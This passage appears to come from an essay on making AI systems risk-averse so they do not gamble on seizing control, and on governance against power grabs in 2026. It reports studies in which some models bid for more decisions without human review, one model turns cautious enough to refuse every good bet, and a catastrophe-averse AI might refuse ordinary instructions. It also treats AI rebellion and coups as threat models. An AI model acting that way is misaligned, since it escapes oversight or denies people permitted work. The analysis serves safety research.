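That is a large effect across 98 orders of magnitude, but the best versions still chose the risky option about three times in ten. If a system had ten independent chances to rebel and a 30 per cent probability of taking each one, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of never rebelling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

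In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach caution as part of a model's character. They wrote short descriptions with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if they always had those descriptions in front of them. The main test used menus of gambles with stated odds, which the training did not include. The results were competitive with those of models trained directly on such menus.

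The advantage was clearest when the researchers changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or replacing numbers with words like "unlikely". In these tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the menus. On the two Gemma models, training on the menus worked as well or better. Plain statements about the model's character also worked better than rules for particular situations.

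#### Does the caution spread too far?

One of the Gemma models became too cautious and refused the bet on every question designed to check that it would still accept a good one. All four models also developed a stronger preference for quick rewards over later ones, although their general abilities and their interest in power changed little.

The effect of such impatience on safety is hard to predict. A system that heavily discounts the future has less to gain from permanent control, but it also has less reason to care about money it will receive in five years. The plan to pay for safety research depends on delayed payments of this kind.

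*Risk-Averse AIs* raises a related problem with systems that care about human welfare and are very afraid of disasters. Such a system might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of one. Suppose obeying would multiply that risk by k, but the system would have a chance P of receiving its pay and using it to soften the disaster. It should obey while

k × (1 − P) < 1

If P is 50 per cent, it will tolerate a doubling of the risk, and if P is 90 per cent, a tenfold increase. An instruction that multiplied a tiny risk by a thousand would require P above 99.9 per cent. The essay therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained aim of maximising welfare.

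The training also does little to restrain the people in charge of a system. The essay suggests that developers could pay AI systems to take larger risks, as hedge funds pay cautious traders to do with the fund's money. A chief executive planning a coup could use the same method. The system might be especially willing to work for its developer, because the developer would have a long record of paying it and the system would have little reason to trust anyone else's promises.

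#### How current models treat risk

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured recent models' attitudes to risk without special training. In one test, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a certain number of tokens. GPT-4.1 would accept about 7.6 certain tokens instead of the gamble, while newer models in the same series required about 9.5, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral. They suspect that newer models increasingly calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose whichever option is larger.

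Claude Opus 5 was an exception. One scenario let a model choose between a guaranteed right to make 14 out of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14 and explained that human oversight catches its mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averages 45, making a small bid for more control on the basis of a simple calculation.

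The four leading models tested on larger sums grew more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the risk of a gamble, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 would accept about 5 per cent less than its average value at the lowest stakes and about 15 per cent less at the highest. Models also tended to become more cautious when researchers told them that their tokens would decide something real, such as how many extra processors they would receive.

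*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also finds stable differences between models. But the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so they can't show how a model would treat a small chance of an enormous prize. A model's answer about an imaginary lottery may also poorly predict what it would do with a real chance to escape control. The increase in caution at $10 million is far too small to matter in a choice between a wage and the world. Someone who would trade a gamble for a sure payment 15 per cent below its average payoff is still much closer to an Expander than to a Homesteader.

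### Who should take part in deciding the future

Some people who worry about lock-in want humanity to deliberate for a long time before making irreversible choices. They disagree about whether ideological fanatics should take part.

One reason to include everyone is fairness. The fanaticism essay adds that a wider range of views makes it more likely that somebody will find the moral truth, if there is one. If there isn't, people may still settle on principles that many different groups can accept. Even if only a few participants reach the best view, they may be able to trade with the others.

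The authors doubt that these arguments extend to fanatics, who are already certain and want to end the discussion. Fanatics may treat any compromise as betrayal, and some of their aims leave nothing to trade. For example, no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. They also doubt that AI would help fanatics to think again. An AI system that served a theocrat's deepest wishes might conclude that he wants the world to match his beliefs, and so protect him from the truth.

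Excluding fanatics would require a test, and a test of beliefs would exclude many people. According to survey figures in the essay, more than half of Iranians and more than 90 per cent of Pakistanis believe that their religion is the only acceptable one. Whoever ran the test could also define fanaticism as disagreement with themselves, and lock in their own values while claiming to keep the question open.

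Exclusion would also change the gamble, because a group that expects no place in the future has a safe share of zero. Its break-even probability is then zero too, so even Homesteaders would fight. Althaus and co-authors recognise part of this danger when they warn that trying to disempower fanatics at all costs would risk conflict.

Much of the disagreement depends on the rules of the discussion. If 15 per cent of delegates are fanatics, a unanimity rule lets them block everything. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, that group alone can neither block a decision nor impose one. The essay also points out that a process can hear many voices and still forbid some outcomes. Bayle similarly proposed to keep persecutors out of power but leave their beliefs alone.

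A list of forbidden outcomes is itself a small lock-in, so it should be short. Bans on torture and on abolishing the next vote would protect other people from fanatics without requiring anyone to pass a test of open-mindedness. Groups that accepted those limits could keep a secure share of the world and live there by rules that outsiders dislike. Neither this nor any other form of inclusion could satisfy a movement that finds its enemies' existence intolerable.

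### When the warning is itself a claim about stakes

Warnings of an AI catastrophe may sound like ideologies that claim unlimited stakes. If AI could kill everyone or enslave humanity forever, almost any measure to prevent that might seem justified, including giving someone enormous power.

But people can fear such a catastrophe without holding unlimited values. The Homesteaders would lose their customs, their children and everything else, so they have as much reason as anyone to prevent it. They might reasonably accept strict controls if they thought the risk was 20 per cent, but they would not give up much to remove a risk of one in a billion. Someone who recommends the same emergency powers at both levels of risk is relying on the size of the stakes, probably by counting all the people who might live in the distant future.

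A warning about losing a race can have the same effect even if the speaker wants very little, because it raises the perceived chance that a rival will take everything. The table above shows how much a change in that chance alone can matter. If two governments each say they must dominate AI because the other would misuse it, each gives the other a reason to do what it fears. Bayle made the same point about persecuting churches.

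The fanaticism essay mentions two strategies that treat this problem very differently. In an "entente", liberal democracies would try to keep a decisive lead in AI. That might prevent a fanatical regime from winning, but every excluded government would also see that it was running out of time to act. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This would lower every state's odds of achieving dominance, although an act of sabotage could itself start a war.

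A warning of catastrophe may be useful to ambitious people and still be true, and if concentrating power really were the only way to survive, refusing to do so would be a mistake. But people who propose new powers can make their case more credible by accepting the same inspections as their rivals, setting a date on which the powers end, and letting somebody else decide whether to renew them. A proposal that exempts its authors from these limits deserves more suspicion, even if the danger is real.

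### Rules and commitments in late 2026

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

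Auditors could make a seizure of power harder if the standards require them to look for secret loyalties and for unrecorded use of powerful systems by insiders. Audits that cover only accidents and cyberattacks would do much less to prevent one. The reported terms also place duties on companies but not on the government, which could itself misuse the technology.

Britain has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which it hopes to negotiate during its G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, addresses the risk of AI systems rebelling but does not specify which humans should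 have control. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI systems would satisfy it, so any protection against coups would have to come from the independent checks.

Many of the binding rules in the European Union's AI Act concern risky uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They may prevent everyday abuses of power, but they were not written to prevent a sudden seizure of the state.

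Some companies have given outsiders more access. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI (November 2026) described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* its agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently but work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

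These arrangements put people whose careers don't depend on the chief executive inside the companies. Plotters would have to deceive these people or keep them away, which lowers the odds of a secret plot. But the companies chose to grant this access, and a contract offers less protection than a law if a company's leaders, or a government pressuring them, decide to end the access.

Anthropic's ownership structure divides power differently, as Fortune describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders' control ends if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days.

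The trust gives the founders a partial check, and the 90-day rule is a kind of expiry date. The structure also protects both from ordinary shareholders, who have almost no control. Whether that makes a seizure of power less likely depends on whether investors or founders are the greater danger, and nobody can tell which from the voting rules. None of these rules would reveal a hidden loyalty in the company's AI systems.

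Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to the idea of AI systems that refuse to help. It tells the models not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. The value of this instruction depends on whether the training works and whether every important version of the model receives it, including any built for the company's own use or for a government. The outside evaluators could check this if they have access to those versions.

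None of these arrangements guarantees any group a share of what AI produces, so they do little to raise the value of the safe option. The reported terms of the accord and the Compact also give one government no way to verify that another has stopped racing, so for now the people and states most afraid of losing must rely on each other's promises.
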